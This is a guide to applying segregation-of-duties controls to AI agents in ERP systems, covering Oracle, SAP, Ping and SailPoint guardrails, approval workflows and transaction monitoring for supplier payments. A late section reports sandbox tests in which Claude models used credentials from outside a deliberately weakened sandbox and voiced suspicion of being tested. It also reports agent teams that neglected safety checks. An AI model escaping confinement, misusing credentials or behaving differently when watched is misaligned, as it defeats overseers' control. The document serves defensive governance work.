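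The software blocks any request that violates a guardrail marked high risk. If the guardrail is marked low risk, an approver can still grant access for up to 90 days, after which the software revokes it unless someone has resolved the violation. That is a long time for an agent that can change bank details and enter invoices, because it may process thousands of invoices in that period. The limit might be reasonable for an employee who still has to finish a training course.

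Oracle gives two descriptions of what guardrails cover. Its *Access Guardrails* limits them to requests made through the self-service page and membership of identity collections (groups of identities). But the instructions for creating a guardrail include an option to enforce it on existing access, which can remove permissions an identity already holds. A company can check which description applies by giving a test account a conflicting permission directly in the target system and waiting to see whether Access Governance reports it. It should do this before turning on blocking for real agents, because removing a permission also stops the work that depends on it.

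Oracle's *Create an Access Bundle* describes a setting that automatically approves any request without a guardrail or segregation of duties violation. This saves approvers time on routine requests from employees. When the request is for an agent, however, the check may find no violation only because the software has no record of the agent's other accounts, so a person should still review the request.

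### Guardrails or Oracle's Risk Management

Access Governance can also send requests for Fusion access to Oracle's Risk Management, the product family that includes Advanced Access Controls, for a check against the company's existing rules. Oracle's *Comparative Review of Segregation of Duties (SoD) Analysis Capabilities* compares this integration with guardrails:

| | Access Guardrails | Risk Management integration |
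|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Fusion and other applications, including third-party ones | Fusion only |
| **Rules** | The company defines them in Access Governance | The rules already in Risk Management |
| **Speed** | Immediate check when someone submits a request | Approval waits for Risk Management to finish |
| **Expertise needed** | The conflicts in every application covered | Setting up and running Risk Management |
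| **Other drawbacks** | More work for Access Governance administrators; duplicate rules if the company also uses Risk Management | No check of third-party applications |

Oracle recommends the integration to companies that already use Risk Management, and guardrails to those that need checks beyond Fusion. The integration alone isn't enough for an agent with accounts in several vendors' systems, because it can't check the agent's rights in the procurement system or at the bank.

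Guardrails can test for conflicts that cross systems, but only those that someone has written down. The company would have to work out which permission in the bank's system corresponds to which duty, and update the guardrail when that permission changes. A company that has both products could reasonably use Risk Management for the detailed rules inside Fusion and write guardrails for a few dangerous pairs that cross systems, such as supplier bank details and payments. The duplication that Oracle lists as a drawback would then be small.

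### Spotting nonhuman accounts during a review

A reviewer working through 200 accounts may not realize that one belongs to an agent. Oracle's *Enhancements to GenAI Security Briefing Report* describes an AI-generated briefing that accompanies each role in a periodic access review and now flags users that are nonhuman or service accounts. Another Oracle release note of the same name describes the same flag for access requests, so an approver can see it before granting the role.

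Administrators have to switch on the briefing separately in each product, and for periodic reviews they also have to enable a newer version of the review worksheet.

The briefing also points out privileges that are unusual for the user's job title. This helps with employees but probably not with agents, which usually have no job title. Christie writes that the briefing then reports that it can't make a determination. From this flag, the reviewer can tell what kind of account it is, but still has to find out which agent uses it, what tools that agent has and where else it has accounts.

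Oracle also uses employee records to choose a reviewer for access requests. The default reviewer is the user's manager, but an agent may not have one. The approver can choose someone else, and should pick a person who knows how the agent works.

### What SAP offers for agents

SAP Cloud Identity Access Governance can test an access request before anyone grants it. SailPoint's *New Capability* describes the product's main purpose as analyzing a user's existing access combined with the requested access. This is close to steps 4 and 5 if the company has linked the agent's accounts and loaded cross-system rules.

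SAP's *Important/interesting new IAG features released in 2024 and 2025* (2025) lists several additions that would help, including rulesets for detecting risks across finance and personnel applications and an app for linking one user's IDs in different systems. Administrators can now also filter users by their attributes when the product copies them from S/4HANA, to reduce the number it has to manage. This could cause trouble, because a filter that keeps only employees would also leave out INVAGENT.

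None of the additions is specifically for AI agents, which SAP manages mainly in other products. In its architecture guide, SAP stores agents' identities in SAP Cloud Identity Services and names LeanIX Agent Hub and Cloud ALM for agent governance, but not Cloud Identity Access Governance. In one of SAP's examples, an architect registers a new agent in Agent Hub, which can lead to the automatic creation of the agent's identity. The example includes no test for conflicting rights.

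A company can test an agent's SAP accounts for conflicting access rights in Cloud Identity Access Governance, as it would any other accounts. Registering an agent doesn't appear to trigger this test, so for now the company should require it before registration. This may change, because in July SAP (2026) listed agent scenarios and support for technical users among the planned additions to Cloud Identity Services.

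### An independent product that tests agents' tools

Ping Identity, which sells identity software for many vendors' systems, has an add-on that treats an agent's tools as entitlements. According to Ping Identity's *Agent Governance*, it works as follows:

1. A connector imports agents from a platform such as AWS Bedrock or Microsoft Copilot. The software stores them alongside employees and marks each one as an agent. For other platforms, the company can load the agents from a file.
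2. An administrator sets the property that lists an agent's tools to count as entitlements, then runs a separate import for the tools.
3. A further component, the inventory collector, finds details such as the agent's credentials, its data sources and the other agents it can pass work to.
4. The administrator writes a rule that two entitlements conflict and applies it only to agents.
5. The software can test the rule when someone requests access and during regular scans.

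The company could write a rule for the invoice agent that "Post an invoice" conflicts with "Maintain suppliers". Ivan's request would then violate the rule before the agent received the new tool. Of these products, this one comes closest to testing the agent itself, since the others test its accounts one by one or depend on someone having linked them.

The check can miss conflicts for several reasons. Ping warns that if the company skips the inventory collector, the software imports only basic information, such as the agent's name and owner. Ping's sample rule identifies tools by their display names, but its instructions call the same tool "Asset Lookup Tool" in one place and "Access Lookup Tool" in another. In a real rule, that mismatch would stop the rule from ever matching the tool. A rule based on names also works poorly for a general tool such as "Update any record".

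The software also lists the agents that an agent can instruct, but the sample rule compares only the entitlements of one identity. A company should check whether its rules treat the payment agent's tools as available to the invoice agent. If they don't, someone has to add those tools by hand in step 3.

A builder may also add a tool directly on the agent platform, without an access request. The software would then have no record of the tool until the next import, so a scan could find any conflict it created only after the agent had the tool.

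Ping lets a company allow only people to request access, so an agent can't request more on its own. The company can also assign a human custodian to each agent. Ping doesn't yet cover agents that employees run on their own computers or agents set up without approval, but it plans to.

SailPoint, a competitor, deals more directly with agents that use several accounts. Its *Agent Identity Security Overview* tells administrators to identify the machine accounts in each system, link them to the agent that uses them, and review the access they give it. The product also reports people who gain excessive permissions through agents, which would help find someone like Carla, who could post invoices through Ben's agent.

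### Whether agents should face the same rules as people

One objection to Oracle's advice to hold agents to the same segregation of duties rules as people is that a broadly connected agent would break so many rules that nobody could use the report. An agent that can perform all five duties in the chair purchase has all seven conflicting pairs. If each duty has four actions in the ruleset, each pair produces 4 × 4 = 16 rules, so the report lists 7 × 16 = 112 violations for one agent. An agent with fifty duties has 1,225 pairs, and if only a fifth of them were conflicts, there would be 245 conflicts before counting the actions.

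The objection to the report's length is valid. Nobody can sensibly investigate 112 violations one at a time, and reviewers who see the same long list every month will probably stop reading it. The company may then exclude agents from the analysis, as some companies already do with service accounts.

But the 112 violations come from only five duties. Approving payments conflicts with three of the other four, so removing that duty clears 3 × 16 = 48 violations. A report grouped by duty would show this in seven lines. The list is long because the agent can do too much, and different rules for agents would not change that. The company can reduce the agent's access in three ways, each with a drawback.

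The company can replace a general tool with one that performs a single task, such as the tool for changing addresses. It also has to narrow the account's role, or the ruleset will keep reporting rights that the agent no longer uses. Someone has to build, test and maintain every tool, and the agent has to stop and ask for help whenever no tool covers a case, which causes the delay Ivan was trying to avoid.

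**Separate agents.** The company can divide conflicting duties among several agents. Two agents can't divide the five duties in the chair purchase without a conflict, any more than two employees can, but three can:

| Agent | Duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Maintain supplier records, record goods receipts |
| Purchasing agent | Place purchase orders, enter invoices |
| Payment agent | Approve payments |

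A company that also marks placing orders and entering invoices as a conflict needs a fourth agent.

Each additional agent needs its own accounts, owner and reviews, and work takes longer when it passes between agents. The separation also disappears if a supervisor agent can instruct all three. Even without a supervisor, three agents running on the same language model may all accept the same forged letter. Separate agents limit what one agent can do after a mistake, but they are a weaker check than three employees, who might each notice something different.

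An agent may need a right only occasionally, for example to correct 300 supplier addresses after the company moves to new software. The company can grant the right for two days and pause the agent's invoice work until someone has reviewed the changes. Somebody has to approve each period of access, so urgent work may have to wait.

An agent can use two conflicting rights at different times. If it can maintain suppliers on Monday and enter invoices on Thursday, it never has both rights at once, but it can still enter an invoice from a supplier it created. A pause between the two grants addresses this risk if someone reviews the supplier changes before Thursday.

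Temporary access can also bypass the check. Christie explains that Oracle's Advanced Access Requests, a workflow for requesting roles, tests standard requests against the company's access controls but skips the test for temporary ones. Approvers then see temporary requests without any conflict analysis, so the company has to run its own test first. The standard edition of SAP's cloud product includes neither temporary access nor periodic access reviews, so some SAP customers will need another product for these.

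Narrower tools are probably the best choice for the invoice agent, because Ivan needs only one small change to supplier records. Separate agents make more sense when a company wants to automate several conflicting duties every day.

### Whether a test of permissions is enough

Other critics think checking permissions misses the main danger. Security Today (2026) argues that agents will cause harm mostly through actions they are authorized to perform, and that governance fails "at the intent level" rather than in the permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a billing-dispute agent that starts exporting customer records, apparently to group customers for some other purpose. Its permissions allow the export, but the company granted them for resolving disputes.

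The criticism is valid but limited. Because the invoice agent's job is to enter invoices, it could still enter a false one after the company has removed every conflict in its access rights, and a check made before access is granted can't detect that.

Security Today plays down permissions too much, though. If the invoice agent can't approve payments, someone else still has to approve the false invoice. The Cloud Security Alliance more usefully argues that permissions should set the outer limit of what an agent could ever do, and that a separate decision should determine whether each request is appropriate at the time. The six steps set that outer limit.

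### When to repeat the check

The result applies only to the agent as it was on the day of the test. The company should repeat the check when:

- **A builder adds or changes a tool.** Oracle suggests considering whether a new connection has changed an agent's risk before making it widely available. This includes new operations on an MCP server that the agent already uses.
- **Any account behind the agent gets a new role or permission**, even if the administrator made the change for another program that shares the account.
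- **The agent can instruct another agent**, or one that it already instructs gains a new duty. A change to the payment agent therefore means testing the invoice agent again.
- **The ruleset changes.** A new rule may apply to access that the company approved months earlier.
- **Two systems start exchanging data.** A right to create suppliers matters more once those records reach the system that pays them.
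- **A mitigating control stops working**, for example because Hana changes jobs and nobody takes over the calls to suppliers.

Products differ in what they retest after a rule changes. According to Okta's *Create separation of duties rules*, a new rule in the company's identity software applies to scheduled reviews and new requests, but not to reviews already under way or requests submitted earlier. If an administrator adds a rule because of a worrying request, that request may therefore still go through. Oracle's guardrails can reassess existing access after they are edited, if the customer chose to enforce them on existing access.

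Oracle Access Governance can also start a small access review when an attribute of an identity changes, such as its department or manager. Adding a tool to an agent changes neither of these, but custom attributes can also trigger a review. A company that keeps its agents in Access Governance could record the date of each agent's last tool change as a custom attribute and start a review whenever that date changes. A person or a script would have to update the date reliably.

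A yearly or quarterly review still helps find changes that nobody reported, but it can't be the only check. C1, which sells identity software, points out that some agents exist for only minutes and may appear and disappear between two reviews, while their credentials remain valid. A speaker on EM360Tech's podcast calls it "literally impossible" to carry out reviews at the speed of agents.

A company that starts a thousand identical agents a day doesn't need a person to review each one separately. It only has to test their shared template once, and again whenever it changes the template. It also has to make sure that no agent can receive additional tools or rights after it starts, and that each agent's credentials expire when it finishes.

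## Controls on what an agent does with conflicting rights

Sometimes a company finds that an agent has conflicting rights and decides to leave them in place. The payables agent with accounts in the procurement system, the ERP system and the bank's platform registers suppliers, enters their invoices and pays them, and it would be of little use without all three duties. The company then has to control how the agent uses its rights, preferably before any payment goes out.

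### A rule based on the supplier's history

When an agent tries to release a payment to a supplier, a transaction-history rule checks who created the supplier's record and who changed its bank account. If the same agent did either, the rule holds the payment until a person has confirmed the details.

```
when account P asks to release a payment to supplier S:
    payer = users_of(P)
    if payer is empty:
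        hold the payment

    for each entry E in the change history of S:
        if E created S or changed its bank account:
            maker = users_of(E.account)
            if maker is empty or maker overlaps with payer:
                if no other person has confirmed E:
                    hold the payment and report E

    release the payment unless a step above held it
```

The function `users_of` looks up an account in the company's list of the people and agents that use each account. If the account isn't on the list, the rule holds the payment because it can't exclude a match.

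Suppose the payables agent releases three payments on a Friday through API-2291, its account at the bank. Nobody has confirmed any of the suppliers' details.

| Payment | Latest relevant entry in the supplier's history | Rule that looks up users | Rule that compares account names |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to the chair supplier | Hana created the record two years ago | Release | Release |
| $4,800 to Norwell Consulting | SVC-PROC-07 created the record on Monday | Hold | Release |
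| $2,150 to a cleaning company | SVC-PROC-07 changed the bank account on Wednesday | Hold | Release |

The cleaning company is a genuine supplier, but the agent changed its bank details after receiving an emailed letter that could be a forgery.

The last column shows what happens if the rule omits the list of users. SVC-PROC-07 and API-2291 are different names, so the rule finds no match and releases everything. An administrator would see an empty report, just as they would in a week when the agent had not touched any supplier it paid.

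The names can differ for other reasons too. The job that copies suppliers overnight may create them in the ERP system under its own account, so the rule should check the procurement system's history instead. An embedded assistant acts under different employees' usernames, so the rule also has to check the agent's identity. If a supervisor agent tells one worker agent to create the supplier and another to pay it, the rule has to treat the supervisor as a user of both workers' accounts.

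The payables agent will trigger the rule on its first payment to every supplier it registers. That is manageable, because one confirmation covers all later payments until the bank account changes. The person who confirms the details should get the supplier's phone number from a source other than the email the agent processed.

The rule covers only one pair of duties. An agent that enters invoices and approves payments could still pay the same invoice twice, and the company needs a separate rule to catch that.

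### Human approval before a change goes through

A company can also require a person's approval before an agent changes anything. For high-impact actions such as changes to supplier bank accounts, Oracle suggests a model it calls "agent proposes, human approves, system executes". Getting approval beforehand matters most for payments. SAP says users can reverse what its Joule Agents do, but reversing an entry in the ERP system doesn't bring back money that the bank has already sent.

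In AI Agent Studio, a builder can add an approval step to a workflow. Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* explains how this step, the Human Approval node, works:

1. The workflow reaches the node and pauses.
2. It sends a message to a reviewer by chat or email, based on a template that the builder has written.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects the proposal. In another version of the node, the reviewer approves it or asks for changes, and the workflow goes back to an earlier step with the reviewer's comments.
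4. The workflow continues along the branch for that decision.

The workflow also continues if an email request times out or the reviewer has used up the permitted rounds of changes. If the next step checks only whether the answer was "REJECTED", it could release a payment no one approved, for example when the request times out while the reviewer is on vacation. That step should release the payment only if the answer is "APPROVED".

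It also matters who receives the approval request. *Human-in-the-Loop Feature for AI Agent Approvals*, a customer's post on Oracle's forum, points out that a similar option on individual tools asks only the current user to confirm their own action. In an Oracle demonstration, an agent asks Eric, the employee who uploaded a supplier's quote, to confirm before it creates a purchase request. This lets Eric catch a misread quote, but it does not enforce segregation of duties, because if Ben asks an agent to change a supplier and post its invoice, Ben also confirms both actions.

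Approval can also depend on the agent requesting it. Oracle's *Tutorial* on adding human approval in Oracle Integration, its service for linking applications, registers the approval as a tool and modifies the agent to call it. If the agent can also call the payment tool directly, a forged instruction might cause it to skip the approval. A fixed workflow step is safer because the language model doesn't decide whether to run it. Oracle's *Workflow Agents* (2026) lists human approval among the steps that control a workflow's path, alongside conditions and loops.

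### What the approver has to see

Even if the company requires approval for every step of the Norwell purchase, the approvers may never check whether Norwell exists. Hana could approve the new supplier because the registration form is complete. An accounts clerk could then approve the invoice because the supplier is on file, and Ivan could approve the payment because the invoice matches the supplier record.

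Each approver saw a proposal that was reasonable by itself. But the same agent had prepared all three proposals using documents from the same outsider, so each approval relied on an earlier one that had involved very little checking.

Ivan's message might read, "Approve $4,800 to Norwell Consulting? The invoice matches the supplier record." To make a real decision, he also needs to know that:

- the agent asking for approval created the supplier on Monday
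- the company has never paid this supplier before
- the bank details came from an email, and nobody has confirmed them by another route
- the invoice has no purchase order or goods receipt behind it
- the payment will go to a particular account number

The builder should fill in these facts from the systems' records, not from the agent's summary, which may repeat a mistake. Mathew describes expressions that pass one workflow step's output to another, so a step can read the supplier record and the message can include the result. The workflow that pays Norwell won't automatically include what happened in Monday's workflow, so it needs a step that looks up the supplier's history.

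Approval should also apply only to the payment that Ivan saw. If the agent could change the bank account after he clicks "Approve", his decision would release money to an account he never checked. Oracle's security guidance suggests tying short-lived authorization to a single action and refusing the action if the context no longer matches. Before releasing a payment, the company could check that the account number and amount match those in the approved message.

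AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and advises pausing only actions where human judgment changes the outcome. In this example, those are adding a supplier, changing a bank account and making the first payment after either. A limit based on the amount is less reliable unless it adds up payments to the same supplier, because five invoices for $960 total the same as one for $4,800.

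### Looking for suspicious transactions in Oracle

Oracle's transaction models look for suspicious activity after it has happened. They are part of Advanced Financial Controls, a companion to the product that finds conflicting access rights. A model uses filters to select risky transactions from business objects, which are sets of related fields such as payments or supplier records. Christie explains that a filter can compare a field with a fixed value or with another field. A company could therefore look for payments made by the user who changed the supplier's bank account, if the objects record both users.

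One of Oracle's ready-made models, "60002: Frequent Changes to Supplier Bank Accounts", finds suppliers whose bank account records changed more than twice in a year. It lists the old and new values for each update. The model would miss a thief who changes a genuine supplier's account for one payment and then changes it back, because that is only two updates. A company could lower the threshold and then look for accounts that return to their original value, which should rarely happen in honest business.

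A model can also return nothing because it has no data. Changes are recorded only if an administrator has turned on auditing and selected the fields, and a cutoff date excludes older changes. The models analyze a copy of the data, so changes made since the last synchronization don't appear either. Before trusting an empty result, the company should change a test supplier's account three times and check that the model finds the changes.

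A single model can't combine Oracle's standard objects from different data sources. The payables agent creates suppliers in one vendor's procurement system and pays them through a bank, so the company would have to import that data from a file no larger than one megabyte. That is plenty for a list of the agent's accounts or a month of supplier changes, but may be too little for a long payment history.

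AI Agent Studio has its own monitoring page, which, according to Mathew, measures things like errors, response times and the amount of text the language model processes. If the agent pays Norwell without a technical fault, the session counts as successful. Oracle's security guidance recommends watching for other signals, including unusual transaction volumes or values, sudden use of riskier tools, and refusals that cluster around one user or workflow. A single $4,800 payment may trigger none of these signals, so they can supplement the transaction-history rule but not replace it.

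### Security Command Center

Oracle's *Agentic AI App* describes Security Command Center, an AI application in release 26C that combines results on access and transactions. The application shows the five roles with the most built-in conflicts, the five users with the most access violations, and the ten users with high-risk transaction violations based on their access. It also recommends actions and lets a reviewer remove a role from a user.

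Showing access and transactions together helps identify the conflicts that someone has used. But a short ranking works better for employees with long lists of conflicts than for the payables agent. If the agent's accounts have no conflicts within any one system, the agent won't appear in the top five. It may not appear even after the company links the accounts, because it has only three conflicts and some employees may have dozens.

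The application depends on data prepared by six teams of AI agents, which an administrator has to run in a set order. The first needs to run only once, and the other five can run on a schedule. They summarize the latest results from the company's access and transaction controls, so they can't correct for an account that those controls left out.

Oracle offers the application under "Controlled Availability" and tells customers to use it only outside production until its general release, so companies can't yet rely on it to monitor a live payables agent.

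### The four questions SAP's logs answer

According to SAP, its audit trail for Joule Agents records who acted, what they were authorized to do, what they did, and on whose behalf. This information describes a single action, but a conflict involves two. The transaction-history rule can link the two actions because SAP's log contains the agent identity that the rule needs. If the supplier or payment is in another vendor's system, the auditor has to combine that system's log with SAP's.

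The log also includes actions that the system blocked. If an agent is only allowed to look up suppliers but repeatedly tries to change their bank accounts, the blocked attempts are an early warning of a forged instruction or a badly designed agent. They won't reveal a toxic combination, because the system permits both actions in it.

### When an agent posts hundreds of items a day

Suppose Ben posts 60 items a month. As the mitigating control for his conflicting rights, the finance director reviews the items each month, spending two minutes on each one. The company then gives the work to an agent that posts 300 items a day, or 6,300 in a month of 21 working days.

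| | Ben | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items in a month | 60 | 6,300 |
| Time to check them all | 2 hours | 210 hours |
| Chance that a check of 60 random items includes one particular false item | 100% | About 1% |

The director can't spend 210 hours a month on this, which is more than a full-time job. If the director keeps checking 60 items, the review still happens every month and the access-risk tool still lists the control, but the control has almost stopped working.

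More false items would be easier to find, though not by much. If the agent posts ten in a month, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 60/6,300)¹⁰ ≈ 9%

To raise that chance to 95%, the director would have to check about 1,600 items, which would take more than 50 hours. Even then, the company could learn of a false payment a month after making it.

So a monthly review designed for Ben doesn't work for this agent, but a narrower and more frequent one could. Suppose the agent creates suppliers or changes their bank accounts 120 times a month, or about six times a day. If an employee spends five minutes confirming each action, the work takes ten hours a month, or half an hour a day, and the employee can do it before the first payment.

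Software can test the other items, since it can handle far more of them than a person can read. For example, Christie describes a filter that groups invoices with similar supplier names, which helps find duplicates entered under slightly different spellings. The director can then check the exceptions and a small random sample, which may reveal a kind of error that nobody has written a filter for.

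The company should recalculate these figures when the agent's workload changes. If reviewing six supplier changes a day takes half an hour, reviewing forty would take over three hours, and the reviewer would be tempted to hurry.

### Whether agents use access they should not

These controls matter less if agents reliably stay within their intended work. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened so that the model could get out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026, Help Net Security) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

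Few companies will connect Mythos to their ERP system, because Anthropic limits it to approved organizations. But the result is probably also relevant to the generally available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows how much an agent's behavior can depend on its model. A company that changes the model behind its payables agent may get quite different behavior with the same accounts and tools, so it should set access rights that would be safe even with a worse model.

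The 3.1% is a share of test scenarios, not of working days or payments, and the tests did not involve an ERP system, so a company can't use it to estimate how often a payables agent would misuse its access. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

The sandbox tests counted cases in which the model used access from outside its assigned environment, which is different from a toxic combination. The payables agent can create Norwell and pay it with accounts the company gave it for those purposes, so a model that never left a sandbox could still do both. The tests are more relevant to stored passwords. If an agent can find another program's login in a shared folder and use it, the company's list of the agent's accounts is incomplete.

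*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, whether agents in a team take responsibility for the overall result. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but could not do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

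With Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, the team's programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. These differences accounted statistically for 84% of the safety gap between single agents and teams on this task. However, the gap varied greatly. It was only 3 points when Mythos Preview agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

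A company that divides conflicting duties among several agents could face a similar problem. The payment agent might see that a supplier's record is one day old and pay the supplier anyway, because checking suppliers is another agent's job. In the study, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, which is a reason not to treat a second agent's approval as equal to a person's.

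The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. On the software tasks, that agent could change any file, whoever had written it. Giving an agent the same access in purchasing would undo segregation of duties, because it could change both suppliers and payments. A company could instead let the agent read every record and hold payments, but not edit any records. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so the company would have to test it first.

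The study used only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks. The agents worked toward a shared goal, and no outsider tried to deceive them. None of the tasks involved supplier records, payments or conflicting access rights, so a company can use the results to help decide what to test in its own ERP system, but not to predict what it will find.

### From tests to actual losses

AppOmni and Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on ServiceNow and Copilot Studio agents, and Oracle warns against a list of dangerous combinations. None of these is a documented case of a company losing money in an ERP system because one agent had conflicting rights. People, not agents, carried out the Amazon fraud that cost millions.

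Such a loss could be hard to recognize. If a forged registration form leads the payables agent to pay Norwell, the company may record the case as fraud by an outsider, and an investigator who checks the three accounts separately will find that each was used only for its assigned task. The ACFE's survey would probably miss the case too, because it covers fraud by people inside an organization.

A company can look for such cases by running the transaction-history rule on the past year's payments. Each match is a payment to a supplier whose record the same agent created or changed, and someone can call the supplier to check the payment. The company should include payments from before it introduced the agent, since the same search will find employees who paid a supplier whose record they had created or changed.
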